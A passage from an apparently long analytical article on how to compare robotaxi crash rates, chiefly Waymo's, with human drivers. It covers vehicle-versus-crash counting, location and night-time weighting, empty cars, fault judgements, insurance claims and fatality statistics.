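A common mistake is to compare a self-driving fleet's crash rate with the number of human crashes per mile. The human mileage includes both cars in a collision, while the company's mileage includes only its own car. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. But two vehicles crashed, so the rate is 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles, which is also what each driver experienced. If a self-driving car drives 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, its company records one crash in 100 miles. Compared with the figure of 0.5, the self-driving car looks twice as dangerous as the human drivers, although it crashed as often as they did.

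In 2022, American police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles, over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. The vehicle rate is less than double the crash rate (1.78 times) because many crashes involve a single vehicle. An automated car that crashes 3 times per million miles is 9% better than human drivers by the vehicle rate, but mistakenly comparing it with the crash rate would make it look about 60% worse.

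Scanlon and colleagues found this error in six publications from 2015 to 2024, including a University of Michigan report by Schoettle and Sivak and a conference paper by Cummings. Correcting it raises the human benchmark by 78%, which helps Scanlon's employer, Waymo, but the arithmetic is right, and IIHS also counts vehicles. Waymo's rate would be lower than the human rate even with the error. Dividing the IIHS human rate of 4.06 by 1.78 gives 2.28, and Waymo's rate of 1.28 is 44% below that, compared with 68% below 4.06.

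Electrek calculated that Tesla's robotaxis had crashed about once every 55,000 miles by November 2025. It compared this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers and concluded that Tesla's rate was nine times higher. The human figure seems to count crashes rather than vehicles in crashes. In 2022, there was one police-reported crash every 539,000 miles, but a vehicle was in such a crash once every 304,000 miles. Using the vehicle figure would make Tesla's rate about 5.5 times higher.

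Tesla's count also includes crashes that a person might not have reported to the police. Electrek acknowledges this and estimates that human drivers go roughly 200,000 miles between crashes when unreported ones are included. If that figure also counts crashes instead of vehicles, correcting it gives about 112,000 miles, and Tesla's rate is only twice as high as the human rate. Scanlon and colleagues give two estimates for crashes with any damage. The higher one, 19.8 vehicles per million miles on surface streets, would put Tesla's rate of about 18 slightly below the human rate. The Tesla cars had only about nine crashes, and human safety monitors may have prevented others, so these data aren't enough to determine how safe the software was.

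Expressing results as miles between crashes can also mislead. In an example Waymo quotes from the RAVE checklist by Scanlon and colleagues, one automated car goes 1 million miles between crashes against a benchmark of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

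### Injured people

People who care about total harm on the roads may prefer to count injured people. Waymo agrees that this makes sense for a whole population, but the count is biased when one small fleet shares the road with everyone else.

Suppose every crash involves two cars and injures one person, and every car, whoever or whatever drives it, is in 4 crashes per million miles. If humans do all the driving, 2 people are injured per million miles, because each crash uses up two cars' involvements. The first few automated cars almost always collide with human-driven ones. Their company therefore counts 4 injured people per million miles, and its cars look twice as dangerous as human drivers. As the fleet grows, more of its crashes are between two of its own cars, so each injured person is set against two involvements. If the fleet accounts for a share *p* of all traffic and cars collide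 at random, then

injured people per million fleet miles = 4 × (1 − *p*/2).

The rate falls to 3 when the fleet makes up half of the traffic and to 2 when it makes up all of it, even though the software has not improved.

One solution is to divide the number of injured people in each crash by the number of vehicles involved. In the example, this gives a rate of 2 however large the fleet is. But as Waymo points out, this method gives more weight to crashes with fewer vehicles. A person injured in a six-car pileup adds only a sixth to each car's total, compared with one for a person injured when a car hits a tree. Researchers can't calculate either version from the federal crash reports, which record only the worst injury in a crash, not how many people were hurt.

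The vehicle rate doesn't reflect how many people a crash injures or how badly. A crash that injures five people adds as much to Waymo's any-injury rate as one that gives a single person a sore neck. Separate figures for serious injuries partly correct this, but they don't show whether Waymo's crashes injure more or fewer people on average than human drivers' crashes do.

### Ranking drivers

In crash research, a "driver-level" rate usually means the same as a vehicle rate, because each crashed vehicle normally has one driver. It is still an average over all drivers. A comparison between individual drivers would instead use each person's long-run crash rate to find the share of drivers whose rate is higher than the automated vehicle's. People need to know that share to judge whether the vehicle is safer than most drivers.

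Public data can't provide it, so the table shows three invented populations in which everybody drives the same distance. The automated vehicle has 3 crashes per million miles.

| Human drivers' crash rates | Average rate | Automated vehicle against the average | Drivers with a higher rate than the automated vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 3.8 | 3.8 | 21% lower | 100% |
| Half at 0.6, half at 7 | 3.8 | 21% lower | 50% |
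| 90% at 2, 10% at 20 | 3.8 | 21% lower | 10% |

The police would record the same number of crashed vehicles in all three populations, and the government would record the same mileage. The automated vehicle could be safer than everybody or than only one driver in ten. Even a car with Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 would be slightly less safe than half the drivers in the population split between 0.6 and 7.

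Differences in distance driven also complicate the ranking, because the average weights drivers by miles while the ranking counts each driver once. If the drivers with a rate of 20 each drove twice as far as those with a rate of 2 and still covered 10% of the miles, they would make up about 5% of drivers. The average would stay at 3.8, but the automated vehicle would be safer than only about one driver in twenty.

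Luck distorts individual drivers' crash records, so researchers have to estimate how much drivers differ and use that to calculate the share of drivers that Waymo's cars outperform. Although the earlier estimates of that share all used the same crash rate for Waymo, they ranged from two in three to five in six because they assumed different amounts of variation among drivers.

### A fleet as one driver

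Waymo's cars run the same driving program, so the fleet is more like one driver with many cars than a population of drivers. Passengers don't risk getting a driver who is much worse than the others, such as a drunk one. At 13,000 miles a year, a person would need about 21,000 years to drive the fleet's 271.3 million miles, so Waymo's record is much stronger evidence about its software than a person's record is about that person's driving.

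The comparison with a single driver isn't exact. The hardware has changed, conditions vary between cities, and people at Waymo give the cars information remotely in unusual situations. But the cars should differ much less from one another than human drivers do.

Self-driving cars that run the same software also have the same flaws. A person who doesn't know the rules about school buses is a danger only where that person drives. When Waymo's software handled stopped school buses badly, any of its cars could make the same error. A correction can also reach the whole fleet, which is not possible with human drivers.

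The fleet's crash rate can therefore change with a software release. Figures from Teoh and colleagues show 16 police-reportable crashes in 9.1 million driverless miles in 2023 and 47 in 40 million in 2024. The rate fell by a third, from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. But a drop that size could be due to chance, and the share of driving in each city also changed.

Waymo defends combining software versions by saying that recent miles dominate the total and that researchers often combine emergency braking systems from several manufacturers. That is reasonable when the aim is to measure what the fleet has done so far, but a combined rate could hide a dangerous update. Suppose one release doubled the injury crash rate for 20 million miles. It would add about 13 crashes to the 182 that Waymo has reported, and the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles, well within the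 current margin of error.

Crash data would be slow to reveal such a problem even if Waymo published the data for each release separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the injury rate, Waymo would need about 35 million miles on each of the two releases. Comparing a release with human drivers takes much less driving. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that a car with a quarter of the national injury crash rate would need only 5.7 million miles to show a statistically significant difference. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so the company could publish a separate comparison with humans every few months. It relies on tests before release to check new software instead of waiting for crashes.

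### Who hits whom

Even a complete and accurate count of crashed vehicles would not directly measure driving quality, because careless drivers also hit careful ones.

| Crashes per million miles | Caused by this driver | Caused by others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Careful human | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Automated vehicle | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The careful human driver causes 90% fewer crashes than the average driver but is involved in only 45% fewer. The automated vehicle is involved in the fewest crashes, perhaps because it is good at getting out of other people's way, but it causes twice as many as the careful human. Someone choosing the safest ride would look at total crashes, while a regulator who wants to know whether the car endangers other people would also look at the crashes it causes.

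Rear-end crashes provide some evidence, because one vehicle strikes and the other is struck. Teoh and colleagues compared these roles in two-vehicle crashes. Waymo's driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice in about 50 million miles, a rate 91% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval: 63% to 98% lower). Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times, which is 40% below the human rate, but the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so the result is consistent with no difference.

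Combining crashes in which a car hits the vehicle ahead with those in which it is hit from behind gives a reduction of about 65%, which hides most of the difference between the two. Waymo's cars very rarely hit the vehicle ahead but are still hit from behind fairly often. Drivers can reduce their risk of being hit from behind by braking smoothly and not stopping unexpectedly. If strange braking by Waymo's cars were causing these crashes, the cars should be hit from behind at a higher rate than human drivers are. The data show no such increase, though 13 crashes are too few to rule out a small problem.

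The researchers also judged whether Waymo's car was the main contributor to each crash. Of the 64 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation, they decided that it was in five and might have been in another five, or 0.1 to 0.2 crashes per million miles. They made no such judgement for human drivers, but if each crash has one driver who contributed most, and the average crash involves 1.78 vehicles, human drivers are the main contributors to roughly 2.3 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would then be 91% to 96% lower, compared with 68% lower for all police-reportable crashes. This estimate depends on judgements about accounts that Waymo wrote, and a careful human driver would also cause far fewer than 2.3 crashes per million miles.

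### Comparing striking and struck vehicles without mileage

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Doyeon Jang examined the same question for all companies that file federal crash reports, most of which don't publish their mileage. Jang used quasi-induced exposure, a method that assumes the vehicles struck in rear-end crashes are roughly a random sample of traffic, because their drivers did little to cause the crash. The number of times a group of vehicles is struck can then stand in for how much that group drives. The ratio of the times the group strikes another vehicle to the times it is struck measures how readily it causes rear-end crashes.

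For human drivers as a whole, the ratio of striking another vehicle to being struck is 1.0, since each crash has one vehicle in each role. For automated vehicles without a driver on board, it was 0.12 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one strike for every eight times another vehicle hit them. Jang counted only crashes with at least a minor visible injury, an airbag deployment or a towed vehicle. Other definitions of a reportable crash gave ratios between 0.08 and 0.15. Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.14, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.45 because there were few crashes.

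The method fails if the automated vehicles' driving style affects how often people hit them. Suppose a fleet strikes other cars 4 times and is struck 20 times, giving a ratio of 0.2. If the cars start braking abruptly and are struck 40 times, the ratio drops to 0.1, as if they had become more careful. Jang found that the automated vehicles were not unusually likely to be stationary when struck (52% were, compared with 65% of human-driven vehicles). But this is a weak check for abrupt braking, because a car that is still slowing down is not stationary.

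The IIHS study is a better test because it includes mileage. In it, Waymo's cars struck other vehicles 2 times and were hit from behind 13 times, a ratio of 0.15, which is close to Jang's. Waymo's cars were probably hit from behind less often per mile than human drivers, so the ratio may understate how much less often they strike other vehicles. But the two studies are not independent, because they use many of the same federal reports.

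The companies' written accounts in those reports can also be misleading about which vehicle struck the other. Jang used a language model to read the accounts and decide. Separate fields recording where the vehicles touched showed that the automated vehicle did the striking in 26 crashes, but the model agreed in only seven of them, so Jang based the main ratio on the contact fields. Teoh and colleagues relied on the written accounts, although people may be harder to mislead than the model was. If they missed strikes at the same rate as the model, Waymo's true number would be about seven instead of two, and its striking rate would still be 66% below the human rate.

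Crashes that involve no other road user avoid the problem of deciding who struck whom. Jang found that their share of driverless crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times their share of human ones, depending on the definitions. Waymo's figures show that its cars also have fewer of them per mile. Over the fleet's 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports no single-vehicle crashes with an airbag deployment, while human drivers would have had about 54. Even allowing for chance, the reduction is at least 93%. Waymo's cars seem to be very good at staying on the road and avoiding fixed objects, as one would also expect a sober, attentive person to be.

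A smaller share of driverless vehicles' crashes also involved one vehicle turning across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic. The share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. This result is less certain because it depends on the language model's classification. When Jang instead counted every left-turn or U-turn crash with another motor vehicle as this type, the driverless share was still lower in the simpler comparisons, but not after Jang adjusted the human data to resemble the places where automated vehicles drive.

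### Judging fault from crash reports

Understanding AI reviewed the reports of 38 Waymo crashes from July 2024 to February 2025 in which an airbag deployed or someone reported an injury. The reviewer considered Waymo clearly at fault in one, in which its car pushed a plastic crate into the path of a scooter in Los Angeles and the rider fell. Fault was unclear in three others, in which a vehicle turned left across the Waymo's path. The remaining 34 seemed mostly or entirely the fault of other people. In 16 of those, somebody hit a stationary Waymo or caused a pileup that included one, and in another eight somebody rear-ended a moving Waymo.

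A later Understanding AI review, which Human Progress excerpted, covered a six-month period and 41 crashes in which Waymo's software or a human driver had made an error. It again found that the software was clearly not at fault in a large majority of them.

The reviewer acknowledges having only Waymo's account of most of the crashes. Sorting them into categories also requires judgement. In three of the 34 crashes, a passenger leaving a Waymo opened a door into a passing car or bicycle. The software may have driven correctly, but a taxi driver who stopped beside a busy cycle lane might be partly blamed. Waymo doesn't publish its own judgements of fault, saying that fault is a legal question.

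Such reviews also lack a human comparison. Others caused 34 of the 38 crashes, but a careful person's crashes might also be mostly other people's fault. And the share of crashes a driver causes doesn't measure how often they cause them. A driver who causes one in ten of their crashes is more dangerous than one who causes half of theirs if the first driver crashes ten times as often.

Insurance claims allow a fairer comparison, because adjusters judge responsibility for human drivers and Waymo alike. Understanding AI describes a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had two pending injury claims that might succeed, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers, and nine property damage claims compared with 78. One of the injury claims arose from a police chase in which the fleeing car sideswiped a Waymo before hitting two pedestrians. Because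 there were so few injury claims, the reduction in them could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%. The 26 expected claims are an average across all drivers, so the study doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful human driver.

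## Separating the driver from the car, the place and the passengers

A fleet can have a low crash rate without driving especially well. Its cars may be newer or use safer roads, and a crash usually injures fewer people when nobody is in the car. Waymo's cars are newer than average and often empty, which improves its results, but they also spend a lot of time on busy streets and at night, which makes its results worse. The 82% reduction in any-injury crashes could therefore overstate or understate how well Waymo's software drives.

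### Tesla's Autopilot and the freeway

Tesla's claims about Autopilot show how misleading a simple comparison can be. Autopilot is a Level 2 system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a person watches the road. In 2018 Tesla began publishing crash rates for cars using Autopilot and for cars whose drivers had only safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, examined the quarterly figures for July 2018 to March 2021. On average, cars using Autopilot had 43% fewer crashes per mile.

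But people used Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Goodall took the mix of roads from an MIT study that recorded 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. About 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of the miles people drove themselves. The second Strategic Highway Research Program, which recorded volunteers' everyday driving, had 2.01 times as many comparable crashes per mile off freeways as on them. Goodall assumed the same ratio for Teslas and recalculated both crash rates as if 28% of the miles had been on freeways, the share in the recordings.

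In the first quarter of 2021, for example, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. Given its mix of roads, its rate on freeways must have been

23.9 ÷ (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01) = 22.32,

and its rate on the ordinary mix of roads would have been

22.32 × (0.28 + 0.72 × 2.01) = 38.6.

The rate for Teslas that people drove themselves rose slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5, so Autopilot's advantage in that quarter dropped from 51% to 22%. Its advantage averaged 10% over all 11 quarters, and in two of them Autopilot did worse than the human drivers.

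Goodall then adjusted for the drivers' ages, which raised both crash rates by about 11%. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, only 0.7% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers. People of that age crash about twice as often as average. The correction was fairly small because Tesla owners also included more people aged 75 or over, who have a high crash rate. Goodall didn't have separate age data for people using Autopilot, so he applied the same correction to both groups, and the gap between them stayed at about 10%.

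The mix of roads therefore explained most of Autopilot's apparent advantage, and differences between drivers, at least as measured by age, explained none of it. Age would matter more in a comparison between Teslas and all American cars, but Goodall couldn't make that comparison because Tesla had not defined clearly enough what it counted as a crash.

These results concern an older system with a human supervisor, so they don't show how safe driverless cars are. Waymo's comparison avoids this mistake by leaving out freeways for both its own cars and human drivers, but differences in the cars or in the streets they use could still affect it.

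### Newer cars and the people who drive them

Automatic emergency braking is common in new cars but often missing from older ones. The Waymo and Swiss Re insurance study mentioned earlier, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, tried to allow for this difference. It compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. According to Human Progress, the human figures come from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles.

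The study used two benchmarks, one for all insured drivers and one for drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The table gives the number of claims over the distance Waymo drove. The figures for newer cars are calculated from the percentages Waymo reports.

| Type of claim | Waymo | All drivers | Drivers of 2018 to 2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 (Waymo 88% lower) | about 64 (Waymo 86% lower) |
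| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 (Waymo 92% lower) | about 20 (Waymo 90% lower) |

Drivers of newer cars had about 18% fewer property-damage claims and 23% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Comparing Waymo with these drivers removes about a fifth of its advantage in property-damage claims (55 fewer claims instead of 69) and a quarter of its advantage in injury claims (18 fewer instead of 24). Waymo had so few injury claims that its reduction in them compared with newer cars could be from 64% to 99%.

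This benchmark changes the driver as well as the car. Goodall points out that well-educated, middle-aged people are more likely than others to buy luxury cars and less likely to crash. Drivers of newer cars could differ from other drivers in similar ways. Suppose the technology in newer cars prevents 10% of property-damage claims and their drivers are 9% safer than average. They would have 82% as many claims as everyone else (0.90 × 0.91). The figure would also be 82% if the technology prevented 25% of claims and the drivers were 9% more dangerous (0.75 × 1.09). The insurance figures don't show which is closer to the truth.

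The uncertainty matters less for Waymo because newer technology and different drivers together account for only a small part of its advantage. It would matter much more for a fleet whose claim rate was 20% below the average driver's. People in newer cars have about the same rate, so nobody could tell whether the fleet's advantage came from better software or just from newer car technology.

Comparing Waymo's cars with human-driven cars of the same model would better separate the car's effect from the driver's. By mid-2023 Waymo was using electric Jaguars in Phoenix. But people who buy a Jaguar are unlikely to be typical drivers, so researchers would still need to know their ages and driving histories.

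Waymo announced the results in *New Swiss Re study* (2024) and called its cars safer than "even the most advanced human-driven vehicles", which goes further than the evidence. The newest models in the benchmark were about three years old by the announcement in December 2024. The study also selected cars by model year, so some may have lacked the latest safety equipment.

### Weighting human crash rates by location

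Waymo's early insurance study, which covered 3.8 million miles, adjusted for location using policyholders' home zip codes, with more weight on those where Waymo drove most. But people also crash away from home. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) instead used the places where crashes happened. All five researchers worked for Waymo, and the location weighting in Waymo's published benchmarks is based on their method.

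They divided each county into cells of about half a square mile. In each cell, they divided the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes by the miles people drove there. They then averaged these rates, weighting each cell by the share of Waymo's miles that its cars drove in it:

benchmark = sum over all cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell).

The weighted rate estimates how often human drivers would crash if they drove in the same places as Waymo's cars. The study used 21.9 million driverless miles through June 2024. In San Francisco, the weighting raised the human rate of police-reported crashes by 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. It raised the rate by 14% in Phoenix and 21% in Los Angeles. For any-injury crashes, the increases were 38% in San Francisco, 19% in Phoenix and 34% in Los Angeles.

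The adjustment does not always favour Waymo. The company's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with fewer crashes per mile than the rest of the city, so the weighting lowered the benchmark. It began to raise the benchmark only as the service spread to the busier northeast. In Chandler, the Phoenix suburb where Waymo's first driverless fleet operated, the weighting made almost no difference.

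The method can't tell dangerous streets from dangerous drivers, however. Suppose careful drivers crash 2 times per million miles and risky drivers crash 20 times, wherever they are. Risky drivers cover 5% of the miles in the suburbs and 15% downtown, so the crash rates are

suburbs: 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9
downtown: 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7

If people do 30% of their driving downtown, the overall crash rate is 3.44. If an automated fleet does 80% of its driving there, the weighted benchmark is 4.34, which is 26% higher. All of that increase comes from the mix of drivers, because a careful driver has the same crash rate in both places.

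Downtown streets are probably more dangerous for everybody because they have more junctions, pedestrians and traffic. But Chen and colleagues expect the weighting to capture differences in who is driving as well as in roads and traffic. The weighted benchmark works for comparing Waymo with the people who drive on the same streets. It would be too lenient as a standard for a careful driver if reckless drivers caused many of the extra crashes.

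The public mileage data on individual roads leave out many small local streets, so the crash rates for some cells may be wrong. The cells are also large enough to contain both quiet and busy streets, and the weighting can't adjust for which of them Waymo's cars use.

### The disagreement over San Francisco

San Francisco is a good test of how much these choices matter. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there than human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer any-injury crashes. The two results differ in the crashes counted, the area covered and the adjustments made to the human rate.

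The table varies these factors one or two at a time. The second and third rows compare Waymo's rate from the IIHS study with the human rates from Chen and colleagues.

| Crashes counted | Human drivers in the benchmark | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable | San Francisco urban area, including Oakland | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
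| Police-reportable | San Francisco County | 1.56 | 5.86 | 73% lower |
| Police-reportable | San Francisco County, weighted by location | 1.56 | 8.08 | 81% lower |
| Injury (IIHS count) | San Francisco urban area, including Oakland | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% lower |
| Any injury (Waymo count) | Waymo's weighted benchmark | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |

Counting only injury crashes, and keeping everything else in the IIHS study the same, raises the estimated reduction from 35% to 76%. Waymo had only five of these crashes in San Francisco, so the reduction could be anywhere from 43% to 92%. The 35% estimate, based on 25 crashes, is also imprecise and is compatible with a reduction of 4% to 58%.

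Gaps in the police records probably explain part of the difference between the two types of crash. Chen and colleagues note that some California police agencies pass on only some, or none, of their reports of crashes without injuries. In the IIHS data, injury crashes make up 53% of recorded human crashes around San Francisco, 43% in Los Angeles and only 29% in Phoenix. Arizona's lower reporting threshold, $300 of damage instead of $1,000, helps explain the Phoenix figure but not the gap between the two Californian cities. If the true share around San Francisco were 43%, as in Los Angeles, the human rate for all police-reported crashes would be about 2.9, and Waymo's rate would be 47% lower instead of 35%.

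The choice of area matters just as much. Waymo's driverless cars operated roughly within San Francisco itself during the study, but the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places across the bay. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but consider the wider area reasonable because people drive throughout it. The wider area is also easier to define. Using San Francisco County instead raises the reduction in police-reportable crashes from 35% to 73%. This comparison is rough, because the county rate covers only passenger vehicles in 2022, while the IIHS data run to 2024 and include all vehicles.

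Results from the other cities also suggest that the area matters. Raising the IIHS injury rates for human drivers to allow for unreported crashes, as Waymo does, gives about 2.0 in Phoenix and 2.5 in Los Angeles. These are close to Waymo's benchmarks of 1.95 and 2.49, though some differences in method may cancel out. In San Francisco the same calculation gives 1.9, less than a third of Waymo's 6.71.

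Weighting by location has a smaller effect, increasing the reduction from 73% to 81%. It has even less effect on Waymo's any-injury result. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 88% lower than the unweighted county rate of 5.82, which includes the correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the human rate is 3.98 and Waymo's is still 83% lower.

The 35% and 90% figures therefore conflict less than they seem to. The IIHS figure probably understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco, because it compares city driving with driving across a wider and apparently safer area. Even if the wider area were the right comparison, Waymo's any-injury rate would be about 64% below the IIHS human rate corrected for unreported crashes.

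### Driving at night

Waymo's regularly updated results don't adjust for the time of day. The government mileage data used for location weighting are annual averages, so they don't show how much people drive at each hour. Chen and colleagues made a first estimate for San Francisco using traffic figures from 2016. Waymo's cars did 40.5% of their driving between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for human drivers. Adjusting for this difference raised the human rate by 5% for crashes with any injury and by 16% for crashes that set off an airbag.

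A later study by Scanlon and colleagues used hourly traffic data from the company Inrix to adjust for location, day of the week and time of day together. It covered 127 million driverless Waymo miles through September 2025. Human drivers driving in the same places and at the same times as Waymo's cars would have crashed at 1.41 to 1.71 times the overall human rate, depending on the type of crash. Compared with this higher benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer any-injury crashes, 86% fewer airbag crashes and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

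Little of Waymo's advantage depends on the adjustments. Dividing the benchmark by 1.41 would reduce the 82% to 75%, and dividing by 1.71 would reduce it to 69%. Without any adjustment for place or time, Waymo would still have had roughly 70% fewer any-injury crashes than the average human driver in the same counties.

Adjusting for time of day changes the mix of drivers, as adjusting for location does. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) attributes the higher risk at night to fatigue, darkness and impaired driving. Darkness affects careful drivers too, but they are not drunk, so their crash rate should rise less at night than the average does. The adjustment makes the comparison with actual night-time drivers fairer but raises the benchmark further above a careful driver's crash rate.

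Daytime results are more useful for a comparison with careful drivers, since fewer people drive drunk during the day. Waymo had significantly fewer any-injury and airbag crashes than human drivers in every time period that Scanlon and colleagues examined. It had 359 fewer any-injury crashes than expected from the adjusted benchmark. Just over half of that difference, 189 crashes, came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., and the other 170 came in the remaining 16 hours.

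### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, while a driverless Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger is empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos in police-reportable crashes (48%) were empty. Of the crashes with an empty Waymo, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% of those with someone in the Waymo.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang estimated how much empty cars affect the injury comparison across all driverless companies. Someone was injured in 28.1% of the driverless crashes and 65.6% of the human ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 43.8% and the gap was 21.8 points. Jang concludes that empty cars account for the 15.7-point difference, or about 42% of the 37.5-point gap.

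This does not mean that empty cars account for 42% of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes. Jang measured how often a crash injures someone, while Waymo's rate also depends on how often its cars crash. A rough calculation shows how much the rate might change. If every driverless car in a crash had someone inside, and the share of crashes with injuries rose from 28.1% to 43.8%, Waymo's any-injury rate would be

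0.67 × 0.438 ÷ 0.281 = 1.04 per million miles,

which is 72% below the human benchmark instead of 82%.

The estimate is uncertain, partly because it relies on only 80 crashes with occupied cars and 87 with empty ones. Jang also warns that trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed. If cars with passengers travel faster, for example, some of their extra injuries come from speed rather than from having more people in the car.

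Waymo replies that its airbag results don't depend on passengers, because the airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The reductions in injury crashes and airbag crashes are both 82%, and without the correction for unreported crashes, the injury reduction is smaller than the airbag reduction. If empty cars explained much of the injury result, the injury reduction should be the larger one.

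This is good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer hard crashes. It is less informative about milder crashes, in which a passenger might report a sore neck but no airbag deploys. Waymo has more than twice as many any-injury crashes as airbag crashes, so empty cars could still noticeably affect the injury figures.

Crashes with pedestrians and cyclists are another useful check because the person hurt is usually outside the car, so empty seats can explain very little of the reduction in injuries. Waymo reports 7 injury crashes with pedestrians over its 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 93, a reduction of 93%. For cyclists, the numbers are 9 and 65, a reduction of 86%. Both reductions are larger than the overall reduction.

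Teoh and colleagues call the effect of empty cars a statistical bias but say that exposing fewer people to injury may also be a real benefit to the public, as long as robotaxis don't add too much traffic. The effect should therefore count in an estimate of total injuries but not in a judgement of how well the software drives, since empty seats would make a bad driver's injury record look better too.

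The distinction matters most for the comparison with very careful drivers. By the rough estimate given earlier, people who drive alert, sober and without mistakes have about 0.8 to 1.0 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 is lower, but a rate of 1.04 would be slightly higher. Waymo's advantage over such driving could therefore come entirely from its empty cars.

The self-driving car's lead over most ordinary drivers is much harder to explain away. For the other 90% of human-driven miles to have a crash rate of 1.04, the riskiest 10% would have to account for 75% of all injury crashes. For a rate of 0.67, they would have to account for 84%. In the 100-Car study, even the riskiest 18% of drivers accounted for only about 58% of crashes and near-crashes.

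## Whether the answer holds for deaths

Supporters of self-driving cars usually argue that the cars will save lives, but most of the evidence so far concerns injuries, which are much more common than deaths. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo paper on human crash rates, reports 16 deaths per billion miles on American roads other than freeways. Waymo's human benchmark for any-injury crashes is about 235 times as high. The mix of drivers also matters more for deaths, because drunk and reckless drivers account for a larger share of fatal crashes than of minor ones.

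### Alcohol, speed and seat belts

According to NHTSA, about 30% of the 40,901 people killed on American roads in 2023 died in crashes with a driver at or above the .08 alcohol limit, and 29% died in crashes involving speeding. About half of the people killed in cars and other passenger vehicles weren't wearing a seat belt, and these unbelted people made up roughly a quarter of all deaths.

These shares can't be added together, because a drunk driver who speeds off the road without a seat belt and dies counts in all three groups. The groups would cover 84% of deaths if they never overlapped and 30% if they overlapped as much as possible. The true share is somewhere in between, because people who drink and drive are also more likely to speed and not wear seat belts.

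Seat belts also differ from the other two factors because they affect whether people survive a crash, not whether it happens. Deaths of unbelted people make human drivers look worse without showing that they drive badly. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, suspects that robotaxi passengers will leave their belts off more often than people in ordinary cars, although Waymo requires everyone on board to wear one.

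In the earlier calculation, leaving out drunk driving lowered the benchmark for crashes of all kinds by only about 3%. It could lower the benchmark for deaths by up to 30%, since drunk drivers cover very few miles. The drop would be somewhat smaller because drunk drivers would still hit some sober ones. A car with a death rate 20% below the average could therefore be more dangerous than a typical sober driver.

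### How many miles it takes

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. The simplest case is a fleet with no deaths at all. If a fleet's true rate would produce three deaths on average over some distance, the chance of seeing none is *e*⁻³, or about 5%. A fleet that covers the distance without a death can therefore rule out that rate, or any higher one, with 95% confidence. The American death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the distance is

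3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million = 275 million miles.

Each death raises the mileage the fleet needs to show the same thing, to about 435 million miles with one death, 578 million with two and 711 million with three. Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety", in an abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*.

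Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 are just short of the first threshold. A few more days or weeks of driving would reach it, but that threshold applies only if there have been no deaths, and people have died in crashes with Waymo's cars.

### The known fatal crashes

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. News reports and crash records show three fatal crashes since then that involved a driverless Waymo. The Waymo was empty in all three and did not start any of them.

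The first was the six-car pileup in San Francisco on January 19, 2025, described earlier. The person who died was a passenger in one of the other vehicles. NBC Bay Area reported that federal records show no earlier fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

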